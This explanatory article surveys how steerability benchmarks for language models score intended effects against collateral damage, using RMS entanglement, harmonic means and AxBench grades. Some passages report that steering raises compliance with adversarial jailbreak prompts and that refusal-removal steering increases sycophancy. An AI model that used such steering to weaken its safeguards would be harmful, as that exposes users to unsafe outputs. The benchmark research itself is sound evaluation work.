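# Scoring rules for steerability benchmarks that penalize collateral damage

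## Steering a language model, and the results a scoring rule must rank

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training gives it habits, such as a certain tone, a certain readiness to refuse requests, and a tendency to favor some opinions over others. Steering means changing those habits towards a chosen value, persona, style or concept. A company might steer its assistant to sound warmer, and a safety team might steer the same assistant to refuse more requests for dangerous information.

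Steerability benchmarks measure how well steering works. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, define steerability as how far prompts can shift a model's behaviour from its baseline, and track that shift as the steering effort grows. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested steering of language features, sentiment and personality, and found that control often weakens as the target becomes more specific.

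Steering also tends to cause unintended changes. For example, a model steered to be warmer may get more facts wrong. This collateral damage is called side effects or entanglement in papers. A benchmark that records both the intended change and the damage needs a scoring rule, a procedure that turns all of a method's measurements into a score, a verdict or a place in a ranking.

### Three ways to steer

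Prompt steering puts an instruction before the user's request. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested two versions. One uses a fixed sentence that tells the model to answer with content related to the chosen concept, even where that makes no sense. The other uses an instruction that a second language model writes for each concept. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, and most studies use it as the baseline for other methods.

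Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected 1,617 real conversations, rewrote every model reply in a warmer tone while keeping its content, and trained five models on the result. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used existing datasets of paired answers. For each of 15 values, such as honesty or creativity, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value and trained the model to prefer that answer.

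Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while it runs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe the common recipe with the example of code safety. The researcher runs the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, records the activations at one layer, and averages each set. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a steering vector, **v**. When the model then handles a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of that vector to the activations **h** at the same layer:

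**h** ← **h** + α**v**

The steering strength α is also called the factor, coefficient or multiplier. At α = 0, the model behaves as it does without steering. Other methods train the vector or take it from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features.

### What steering strength does

Steering has little effect when α is too small and makes the output incoherent when α is too large. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, so over some range of α the off-target tokens are becoming less likely while the target tokens are still becoming more likely. At much larger α, nearly all the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The useful range, which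 they call a "sweet spot", lies below that point. The peak also varies between prompts, so a strength that suits one prompt can be wrong for another. They checked their predictions on eleven language models.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports experiments on steering towards seven kinds of question. The target score rose with the steering coefficient for all seven and passed 0.9 for four, but fluency and formatting got worse at large coefficients.

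Fine-tuning also has adjustable settings. In the training method that Arora and colleagues used, lowering a setting called β makes the new preferences take hold more strongly. Averaged over their models, honesty appeared in 59% of answers at the lowest β and 16% at the highest. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes adjusting the training reward itself. Raising the reward for helpfulness made the fine-tuned models more helpful and also more harmful.

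Prompts have no such number, but their length can serve as a crude substitute. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote persona prompts in short and long forms. Their shortest "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers, by 8.9 percentage points, and the longest raised them by 17.7 points, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest versions and to 66.3% with the longest.

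### Why one push moves other behaviour

Evidence suggests that language models do not store traits such as warmth, accuracy and caution separately, so turning one up tends to change others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours and steered three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) towards each one that responded reliably, about 50 per model. They scored all 67 behaviours each time. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs were linked, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. Random steering directions barely changed the scores, so the links do not come from disturbing the model in general.

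Much of this traces back to a few shared patterns. One, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation that Ong and colleagues measured. Steering towards more initiative therefore tends to bring longer explanations, and steering towards brevity can make a model seem less expert. The links do not always run both ways. In one of the three models, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the coupling, so researchers have to measure the damage or find a better way to forecast it.

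Fine-tuning has a related problem, because examples that express one value usually express others too. Arora and colleagues found that training for creativity also brought out innovation, and training for justice brought out fairness. Less predictably, creativity training lowered refusals of harmful requests by more than training for violence or deception did, while training for empathy, honesty or legality raised refusals. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed.

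Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to be warm. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often, on average, across four tests of medical knowledge, general facts, common falsehoods and disinformation. As a control, they trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Errors ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, which indicates that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the extra errors. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, GSM8K and a test of refusing harmful requests, apart from one small model that did worse on MMLU. A benchmark that used only those three tests to measure off-target effects would have recorded almost no damage.

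Collateral damage also depends on the model. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering across safety-related behaviours, making a model refuse less also worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). Across steering targets, the unintended change in social behaviours exceeded 10% on one model and was near 5% on the other two.

### The table of results

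Before ranking methods, a benchmark produces a large table. Each row is one method at one steering strength, and each column is a metric. One column holds the target effect, which is how far the intended behaviour changed, and the rest hold off-target metrics such as accuracy, fluency or refusal of harmful requests. Yang and colleagues filled such a table for 23 methods on two small open-weight models, with one target column and eleven off-target columns. They tried 14 strengths for most of the activation steering methods.

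The other rows have to be compared with the unsteered baseline, which is the same model on the same test items with no steering. An accuracy of 0.70 is a loss if the unsteered model scored 0.80 and an improvement if it scored 0.60. Yang and colleagues found such improvements with some weak interventions. The target column also needs a baseline. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to answer MMLU questions in a range of styles. Without steering, both models already scored 4.9 out of 5 for sounding professional, against 1.0 for being humorous, so little of a steered model's professional tone on exam questions can be credited to the steering method.

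Some cells come from counting, such as the share of right answers on a multiple-choice test. Warmth and fluency can't be counted, so researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs by a written rubric. Yang and colleagues took their judge prompts from an earlier benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly the concept appears, and grades fluency and relevance to the user's request with separate prompts. Under each rubric, the judge must ignore everything else, so a garbled answer that mentions the concept clearly can still get a 2 for the concept.

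For AxBench, five people each scored 30 steered responses. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as good as another human rater, but neither correlation is high, so a small gap between two methods' judge scores may mean very little.

### Why the table does not rank itself

One steering method rarely comes out best on every measure, so how to rank the methods is open to argument. The study by Sprejer and colleagues is small enough to show in full for one model, Llama-8B. They compared an unsteered control, simple prompting, Auto Steer, and prompting combined with Auto Steer. Auto Steer is a tool from the company Goodfire that finds features inside the model and turns them up or down. An LLM judge scored behaviour (the target effect) and coherence, each out of 5, and accuracy is the share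 of MMLU questions answered correctly.

| Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (unsteered) | 2.782 | 4.568 | 0.641 |
| Simple prompting | 2.981 | 4.625 | 0.662 |
| Auto Steer | 3.338 | 2.241 | 0.463 |
| Prompting and Auto Steer combined | 3.860 | 2.524 | 0.529 |

Prompting beats the control in all three columns, and the combined method beats Auto Steer in all three, so these pairs are easy to rank. Comparisons like these determine the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats in this way. Prompting and the combined method are harder to rank, because the combined method scores 0.88 points higher on behaviour but 2.1 points lower on coherence and 13 percentage points lower on accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues judged that prompting had the best overall balance, and most people would probably agree. But the table alone does not determine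 the choice, because a reader who wanted the strongest possible change of style, say for a comic character whose facts do not matter, could reasonably choose the combined method.

Steering methods are harder to rank when a benchmark has more off-target metrics. Yang and colleagues ranked their methods separately on each of these metrics, and the rankings did not match. The ranking by false refusals, where a model turns down harmless requests, had little in common with most of the others and sometimes ran opposite to them.

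Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that a single measure can conceal unwanted shifts. They asked models to rewrite texts along chosen dimensions, such as reading difficulty or length, and split each change into the part the user had requested and the part at right angles to the request. Even for the model that did best on this measure, the median ratio of unrequested movement to total movement was 0.718. A score based only on the requested dimension would have missed most of this unrequested movement. A benchmark needs a scoring rule to rank results, but every rule discards some of the information in the table.

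### Four invented methods

The small example below uses invented numbers to help show what each rule discards. Four methods, named Weak, Mild, Medium and Strong, steer the same model towards the same target behaviour. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Target behaviour | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Weak | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.948 |
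| Mild | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

For each row, gain is the rise in target behaviour over the unsteered model, and damage is the average of the losses in accuracy and safety. Medium loses 0.10 on each, so its damage is 0.10. Strong loses 0.01 of accuracy and 0.35 of safety, so its damage is 0.18.

| Method | Gain | Damage |
|---|---|---|
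| Weak | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Mild | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Strong | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Weak barely steers the model and causes almost no collateral damage. Strong nearly reaches the target but lowers the model's safety score by more than a third. The scoring rules that researchers use rank different methods first among these four, even though the results are the same.

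## Measuring collateral damage before scores are combined

The damage column for the four invented methods is an equally weighted average of losses on only two off-target metrics, each measured in raw points relative to the unsteered model. These choices vary across benchmarks. A scoring rule uses only the resulting numbers, so it cannot penalize damage that nobody measured or that cancelled out in an earlier average.

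### Choosing which behaviours to test

Every off-target metric takes more compute, so most steering studies use only a few. Yang and colleagues found gaps in all the earlier benchmarks they compared. AxBench checks whether a steered model's answers are fluent and relevant to the request, but not whether the model has lost knowledge or become less safe. FaithSteer-Bench, which tests how reliable steering would be in real use, checks for lost abilities but not for worse language or safety. Yang and colleagues also had to limit compute in their own suite, so they ran the lighter tests, such as MMLU, on all 500 of their steering concepts and the heavier ones, such as mathematics and JailbreakBench, on only 50.

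Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, sort off-target metrics by how closely they relate to the behaviour being steered. They use the word specificity for changing only the intended property, and they divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that the model keeps behaviour closely related to the target.
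- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also holds up under unusual conditions, such as prompts written to defeat the model's safeguards.

They reviewed 12 earlier studies of steering. Eight measured general specificity, two measured control specificity, and none measured robust specificity.

Their main example is over-refusal, another name for the false refusals that Yang and colleagues measured. A model might turn down a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The target effect is more compliance with these harmless requests, and the control property is refusal of harmful ones. To test robustness, Goyal and Daumé placed each of 25 adversarial prompts, texts that try to get a model to drop its safeguards, in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 2,500 test items.

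They tried five activation steering methods on four open-weight models. One takes the difference between average activations, as in the code-safety recipe, and another uses the weights of a classifier. Two more train the vector directly. The last, partial orthogonalization, removes from the over-refusal direction whatever it shares with the direction for genuine refusal. The other four methods also learned from examples of correct refusals, to help protect that behaviour. Goyal and Daumé report these results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the top row gives the unsteered scores and the others give changes from them:

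| Method | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU accuracy | Safety, ordinary harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised steering vector | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
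| Partial orthogonalization | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

A benchmark that tested only ordinary harmful requests would record a safety loss of 0.04 or less for four of the five methods, but every method loses at least 0.19 under adversarial prompts. The gap is similar in the other three models, where safety changed by between −0.08 and +0.05 on ordinary harmful requests and fell by between 0.05 and 0.18 under adversarial prompts.

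Part of the gap may come from how Goyal and Daumé tuned the methods. They chose each steering strength to maximize compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with ordinary harmful ones, without using adversarial prompts. They also suggest, based on the models' activations, that adversarial prompts make the model represent a harmful request more like a harmless one, so steering that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases compliance with adversarial prompts.

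They found the same pattern when they steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory. The models stayed fluent and still answered well from memory when they had no document, but irrelevant or misleading documents led them to wrong answers more often.

*SteeringSafety* measures side effects broadly, using 18 datasets grouped into nine areas, including refusal, hallucination, bias, social behaviours, reasoning and moral judgment. It applies five steering methods to three models, each time aiming to remove refusals, reduce one of two kinds of hallucination or reduce one of two kinds of bias, and then measures the areas it did not target. Removing refusals changed social behaviours by 12.9 percentage points but reasoning by only 0.9, on the benchmark's measure of unintended change, so testing reasoning alone would have made the intervention look almost free of side effects.

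### Subtracting the unsteered score

Benchmarks differ in the order of subtraction. Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the baseline, so damage is positive, while Goyal and Daumé do the reverse, so damage is negative.

Before subtracting, researchers usually convert every metric so that a higher score is better. An attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, becomes one minus that rate. A measure of social bias is harder to convert, because a model can lean towards a stereotype or against it and the best score is zero. Yang and colleagues use the negative of the score's distance from zero. A model that moves from a bias of +0.1 to −0.1 then shows no change, although its answers now lean the other way.

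For some metrics, neither a higher nor a lower score is better. *SteeringSafety*, for example, tests political views by measuring how often a model agrees with left-leaning statements. A shift in either direction is a side effect but not clearly a loss, so the benchmark reports only its direction and size.

The same test shows how much scores can depend on how answers are counted. The developers normally search a model's output for one of the permitted answers and treat its absence as a real effect of steering. On the political questions, steered versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave no permitted answer about two-thirds of the time. The developers switched to comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each permitted answer, because the two methods gave very different results. The new method measures which opinion the model favors rather than whether it still follows the format.

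### Telling damage from noise

A steered score almost never equals the baseline exactly, even when steering has done no harm, because language models often pick their words partly at random, test sets are small, and LLM judges are imperfect. Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix is a good example of how to separate real side effects from these fluctuations. Each row is a behaviour they steered, each column is one of the 67 behaviours they measured, and each cell records how much steering the row's behaviour changed the column's.

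To fill a cell, they did the following:

1. They found the widest range of steering strengths at which the model's text stayed coherent. Text failed this check if it became too repetitive, or if the unsteered model found it much less probable than normal text.
2. They picked five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generated four answers at each, for each of 96 prompts. An LLM judge scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.
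3. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line through the judge's scores for the measured behaviour as strength increased. The slope of the line shows how quickly the behaviour changed.
4. They averaged the 96 slopes and multiplied the average by the width of the strength range. The result is the total change in score across the range.

They then tested whether the average slope differed reliably from zero. The test statistic is

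t = M / (s / √P)

where M is the average slope, s is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts, and P is the number of prompts. A cell gets a large t when most prompts move in the same direction by similar amounts. If a few prompts jump around and the rest do nothing, s is large and t is small.

Testing thousands of cells also produces false alarms. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 cells on their smallest model, so with the usual 5% threshold, about 170 would look significant by chance even if steering had no side effects. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit false alarms to an expected 5% of the cells that pass. On that model, 1,124 cells passed, and they set the rest to zero.

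Several checks support the result. The cell rankings in matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts correlated at between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the model. Among the 100 largest effects in each half, at least 99% had the same sign in the other half. The random steering directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, while the median significant side effect was between 0.20 and 0.25.

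The method still misses some damage. The smallest effect it could detect was between 0.10 and 0.12 points, so a smaller real effect is usually scored as zero. A benchmark that adds up many off-target metrics could miss a lot of damage this way, because many small losses may matter as much as one large one. Effects can also cancel across prompts. If steering makes a model more cautious on half the prompts and less cautious on the other half, the average slope is near zero. A significance test also cannot correct a judge that is consistently wrong. When one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings reached the target correlation of 0.70 on only four.

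On Goyal and Daumé's 500-question test, difference in means lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy by 0.07. They found that this loss was not statistically significant. That does not show that accuracy was unharmed, though a reader could easily take it that way. A larger test might have confirmed the loss or shown that it was noise.

Ignoring noise also causes errors. Suppose a method has no real side effects, but random error moves each of ten off-target scores up or down by 0.02. The average change will be close to zero, but the average absolute change will be 0.02. A benchmark that uses absolute changes will give this method the same damage score as the invented method Mild, which really did lose 0.02 on both metrics.

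### Choosing a scale for gains and losses

The next decision is whether to report changes in raw points or relative to another value, such as the unsteered score. In the table above, steering Llama-3.1-8B lowered safety under adversarial prompts by 0.19 to 0.30. Goyal and Daumé describe this as a drop of 35% to 55% because they divide by the unsteered score of 0.55. The choice can change how two results compare. Difference in means lowered safety under adversarial prompts by nearly the same amount for Llama-3.2-3B (0.15) and Gemma-2-2B (0.16). But their unsteered scores were 0.92 and 0.60, so the relative losses were 16% and 27%.

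*SteeringSafety* uses a relative scale for the target effect and a raw scale for damage. Write y for the unsteered score on a dataset and y′ for the steered score, both from 0 to 1. Its two measures are:

Effectiveness = average over the target datasets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Entanglement = √( average over the off-target datasets of (y′ − y)² )

The denominator of the first fraction, 1 − y, is the headroom, the most that the score could still rise. Raising a score from 0.20 to 0.30 uses an eighth of the headroom, so the method's effectiveness is 0.125. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 uses half, so the effectiveness is 0.5. The developers argue that the same gain should count for more when the model already does well, because improvement is harder then.

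They chose not to divide entanglement by the remaining headroom, because it combines many datasets with very different starting points. If they did, a one-point rise on a test where the model already scored 99% would count the same as a 100-point rise on a test where it had scored zero, since both use all the remaining headroom. Raw points let readers see how large the unintended changes are in practice.

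This is a reasonable choice for entanglement, but it can hide large relative changes. Suppose steering lowers one model's safety from 0.99 to 0.94 and another's from 0.50 to 0.45. Both lose 0.05, which means 50 more unsafe answers for every 1,000 harmful requests. However, the first model now gives six times as many unsafe answers as before, while the second gives only a tenth more. Someone who chose the first model for its safety record might consider its loss much worse.

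Dividing by headroom causes a different problem when steering fails, because effectiveness cannot exceed 1 but can fall far below −1. If the unsteered model scores 0.90 and steering lowers this to 0.70, effectiveness is −0.20 / 0.10 = −2. In an average over several targets, this one failure would cancel two perfect successes.

Applied to the invented methods, the two formulas give:

| Method | Gain | Effectiveness | Average loss | Entanglement |
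|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mild | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Strong | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.248 |

Effectiveness leaves the order of the methods unchanged, because all four start from a score of 0.10 and so have the same headroom. Headroom would matter if the benchmark averaged over several targets or models. Entanglement changes the comparison even here, because it squares the losses and so gives larger ones more weight. Medium's two losses are equal, so squaring makes no difference, but almost all of Strong's loss is in safety. Strong therefore goes from 1.8 times as damaging as Medium to about 2.5 times. A benchmark that uses the root mean square penalizes a method more for concentrating its damage in one place. This affects any score built from the two measures, such as the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement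 that *SteeringSafety* also reports.

### Measuring side effects as a share of movement

Chang and colleagues scale side effects by how much the model changed the text. They treat each text as a point in a space of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. They compute each attribute with a fixed formula, which avoids the errors of an LLM judge, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A rewriting task then has three points: the source text, the user's goal, and the model's output.

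The steering error is the straight-line distance between the output and the goal, and it has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the line from the source to the goal, which means the model did too much or too little of what the user asked. Chang and colleagues divide it by the length of that line. Side effects, which they call orthogonality, are the error at right angles to the line. They divide this by the distance the model moved the text.

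Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 on both. It has raised difficulty by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. It has also raised formality by 0.3, which the user didn't request. The text moved a straight-line distance of 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71.

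They found something close to this. They gave each model 2,048 requests, from 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects barely improved. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest side effects in the Llama family, and its median steering error was 0.452. Choosing levels at random would have given 0.770.

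Some side effects come from attributes that usually go together. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well. Its median steering error was 0.404 for requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions.

A drawback of this definition is that it counts any error at right angles to the request as a side effect, even when the error involves only attributes that the user asked to change. Suppose the user asks for a text that is 0.3 harder and 0.3 longer, and the model makes it 0.3 harder without changing the length or anything else. The side-effect score is again about 0.71, although the model has only done half of what the user asked. In the main test, each request covered three of the four attributes, so the reported side effects probably include a good deal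 of incomplete work.

A model can also score well by doing nothing, since a text that has not moved has no side effects. Chang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good outputs, on a simpler task with only difficulty and formality. They tried three different rewards, and the table gives the average scores, where lower is better:

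| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The model rewarded only for avoiding side effects almost eliminated them, but it did worse at the task than before training. The model rewarded for low steering error did best overall, but its side effects were slightly higher than the original model's, partly because the original had copied the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests and the trained model no longer did this. A low damage score therefore means little without a measure of the target effect, and the same problem applies to the invented method Weak.

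### Letting improvements offset losses

Steering can improve an off-target behaviour as well as damage it. A benchmark has to decide whether to count an improvement as a benefit that offsets losses, as damage because nobody asked for it, or as neither. Suppose a benchmark has two off-target metrics, accuracy and safety, and steering can move each by 0.20. The last column squares only the losses and treats improvements as zero.

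| Outcome | Accuracy change | Safety change | Signed average | Root mean square of all changes | Root mean square of losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both improve | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One improves, one gets worse | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Both get worse | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a model loses a fifth of its safety score and gains the same amount in accuracy, the signed average of the changes is zero, the same as for a model that did not change. Few people would accept that trade in a medical assistant. The root mean square of all changes counts improvements as damage, so a model that improved on everything can get the same damage score as one that got worse on everything.

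*SteeringSafety* uses the root mean square of all changes, so its entanglement score counts improvements as damage. Its developers checked how much this matters by splitting the score into two parts. They set the sign of each change so that negative always meant harm, and they left out the political test because it has no harmful direction. They then applied the same formula to the losses alone and to the improvements alone. The two parts fit together exactly:

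Entanglement² = Harm² + Benefit²

Of 990 off-target changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial, and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 60% of the nonzero changes but accounted for 84.3% of squared entanglement, so losses tended to be larger than improvements. Treating entanglement as damage is therefore roughly right for most purposes.

But entanglement is not always mostly harmful. The developers split their results into 18 combinations of a steered area and an affected area, and harm made up more than half of entanglement in 17 of them. The exception was the effect of removing refusals on epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and whether a model quietly changes a user's stated opinion when rewording it. Entanglement there was 6.6 points, one of the larger values in the table, but harm accounted for only 30% of its square, and most of the change was improvement.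 Harm made up 52% of the effect of steering against bias on hallucination, and 99% of the effect of removing refusals on social behaviours.

The better measure depends on the benchmark's purpose. If the benchmark tests whether a steering method is precise, any unintended change is a failure, even an improvement, because a method with unpredictable effects might do harm on another model. If it tests whether a steered model is safe to use, improvements should not count against the model. Reporting harm and benefit separately serves both purposes, and readers can still combine them.

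Averages over models can hide damage, as averages over metrics can. In *SteeringSafety*, steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 28% to the left on one model and up to 25% to the right on another. A signed average of those two shifts would be 1.5% to the left, making the method appear to have little effect on political views. The benchmark avoids this by squaring the changes before averaging them.

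The choice between signed and unsigned measures can also change which method looks worst. The developers re-ranked the methods by harm alone, separately for refusal, hallucination and bias steering. The most and least damaging methods stayed the same for two of the three.

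## Harmonic means of target effect and quality

The simplest way to rank steering methods is to average their scores. An ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, lets a strong result on one measure make up for a terrible result on another. A method that forces its concept into every sentence and turns the text into gibberish can still get a respectable score. Several benchmarks therefore use the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

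H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A low score has a large reciprocal, so one low score is enough to pull H down sharply.

The harmonic mean only works for positive scores, so researchers enter the quality that remains after steering, such as an accuracy of 0.78, rather than the loss of 0.02.

### How AxBench grades a response

AxBench is the main example of this rule, and several later benchmarks reuse its grades. Wu and colleagues tested steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open-weight models from Google, at two layers of each. For each of these four settings, they drew 500 concepts from lists of features that sparse autoencoders had found in the models. Many are oddly specific, such as references to rental services and their equipment, or pieces of C++ syntax. About two-thirds of all the concepts concern ordinary text, and the rest code or mathematics.

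The steered model responds to general instructions, and GPT-4o-mini grades each response separately on concept, relevance and fluency, from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt that covered everything, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency grade because a steered model can otherwise score well by producing fragments of words that relate to both the concept and the instruction but make no sense. They also had the judge write an explanation before each grade, which worked much better in their trials than asking for the grade alone.

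The score for a response is the harmonic mean of its three grades, or zero if any grade is zero. The benchmark averages these scores over all responses and concepts, so a method's final score lies between 0 and 2.

### What the harmonic mean does to three grades

Three grades of 0, 1 or 2 can produce only five different harmonic means. The table compares them with three other ways of combining the same grades. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three grades, and the minimum is the lowest grade. The order of the grades makes no difference.

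| Grades | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harmonic and arithmetic means differ mostly because of zeros. Of the 27 possible sets of grades, 19 contain at least one zero and so have a harmonic mean of 0. An unsteered model that gives a fluent, relevant answer without mentioning the concept gets 0 for the concept and 2 each for fluency and relevance. The arithmetic mean of these grades is 1.33, higher than the 1 given to a response graded 1 on all three, while the harmonic mean is 0.

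This veto depends on how the benchmark numbers its grades. If the judge used 1, 2 and 3 instead, the last row would become 3, 3 and 1, with a harmonic mean of 1.8. The mediocre response above it would become 2, 2 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 2. A response that failed completely on one grade would then score only slightly lower than one that was mediocre on all three.

Above zero, the harmonic mean still gives more weight to the weakest score. Suppose that score xᵢ rises by a small amount d. Its reciprocal falls by about d / xᵢ², so the sum of the reciprocals falls by the same amount. Since H is n divided by that sum, H rises by about d × H² / (n xᵢ²). The sensitivity of H to each score is therefore:

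∂H/∂xᵢ = H² / (n xᵢ²)

At grades of 2, 1 and 1, the harmonic mean H is 1.2. Its sensitivity is 1.44 / 12 = 0.12 to the strong grade and 1.44 / 3 = 0.48 to each weak one, so a small improvement in a weak grade raises H four times as much as the same improvement in the strong grade. The arithmetic mean would have a sensitivity of 0.33 to each grade.

The four-to-one ratio holds only for small changes, but AxBench grades change by whole points. If the grades are 2, 1 and 1, raising one of the 1s to 2 adds 0.3 to the score, and lowering the 2 to 1 subtracts 0.2. The formula is more useful for benchmarks that apply the harmonic mean to averages over many test items, because averages can change by small amounts.

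### Averaging responses or averaging grades

AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's three grades and then averages over responses. A benchmark could instead average each grade over all responses and then take the harmonic mean of the three averages, which can give a very different result.

Suppose a method produces two responses. One discusses the concept fluently but ignores the user's request, so its grades for concept, relevance and fluency are 2, 0 and 2. The other answers the user but never mentions the concept, so its grades are 0, 2 and 2. Each response has a harmonic mean of 0, so the method's AxBench score is 0. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. A method whose every response got 1, 1 and 2 would also score 1.2, even though its responses combine the concept with a relevant answer.

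AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's grades, then averages across responses. Averaging the grades first never gives a lower score, and it gives a higher one whenever a method fails on different grades in different responses. AxBench's order is therefore better at detecting a method that ignores the user in some responses and the concept in others.

AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's grades before averaging across responses, so every grade must come from the same response. Accuracy on MMLU and refusals on JailbreakBench come from separate sets of questions, so no single response has both scores. A benchmark that includes such tests in its harmonic mean has to average each one first.

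### The AxBench results

The table shows the AxBench scores of four methods. For each method, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the best harmonic mean on a separate set of instructions. ReFT-r1 is one of the methods that train the steering vector directly.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
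| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

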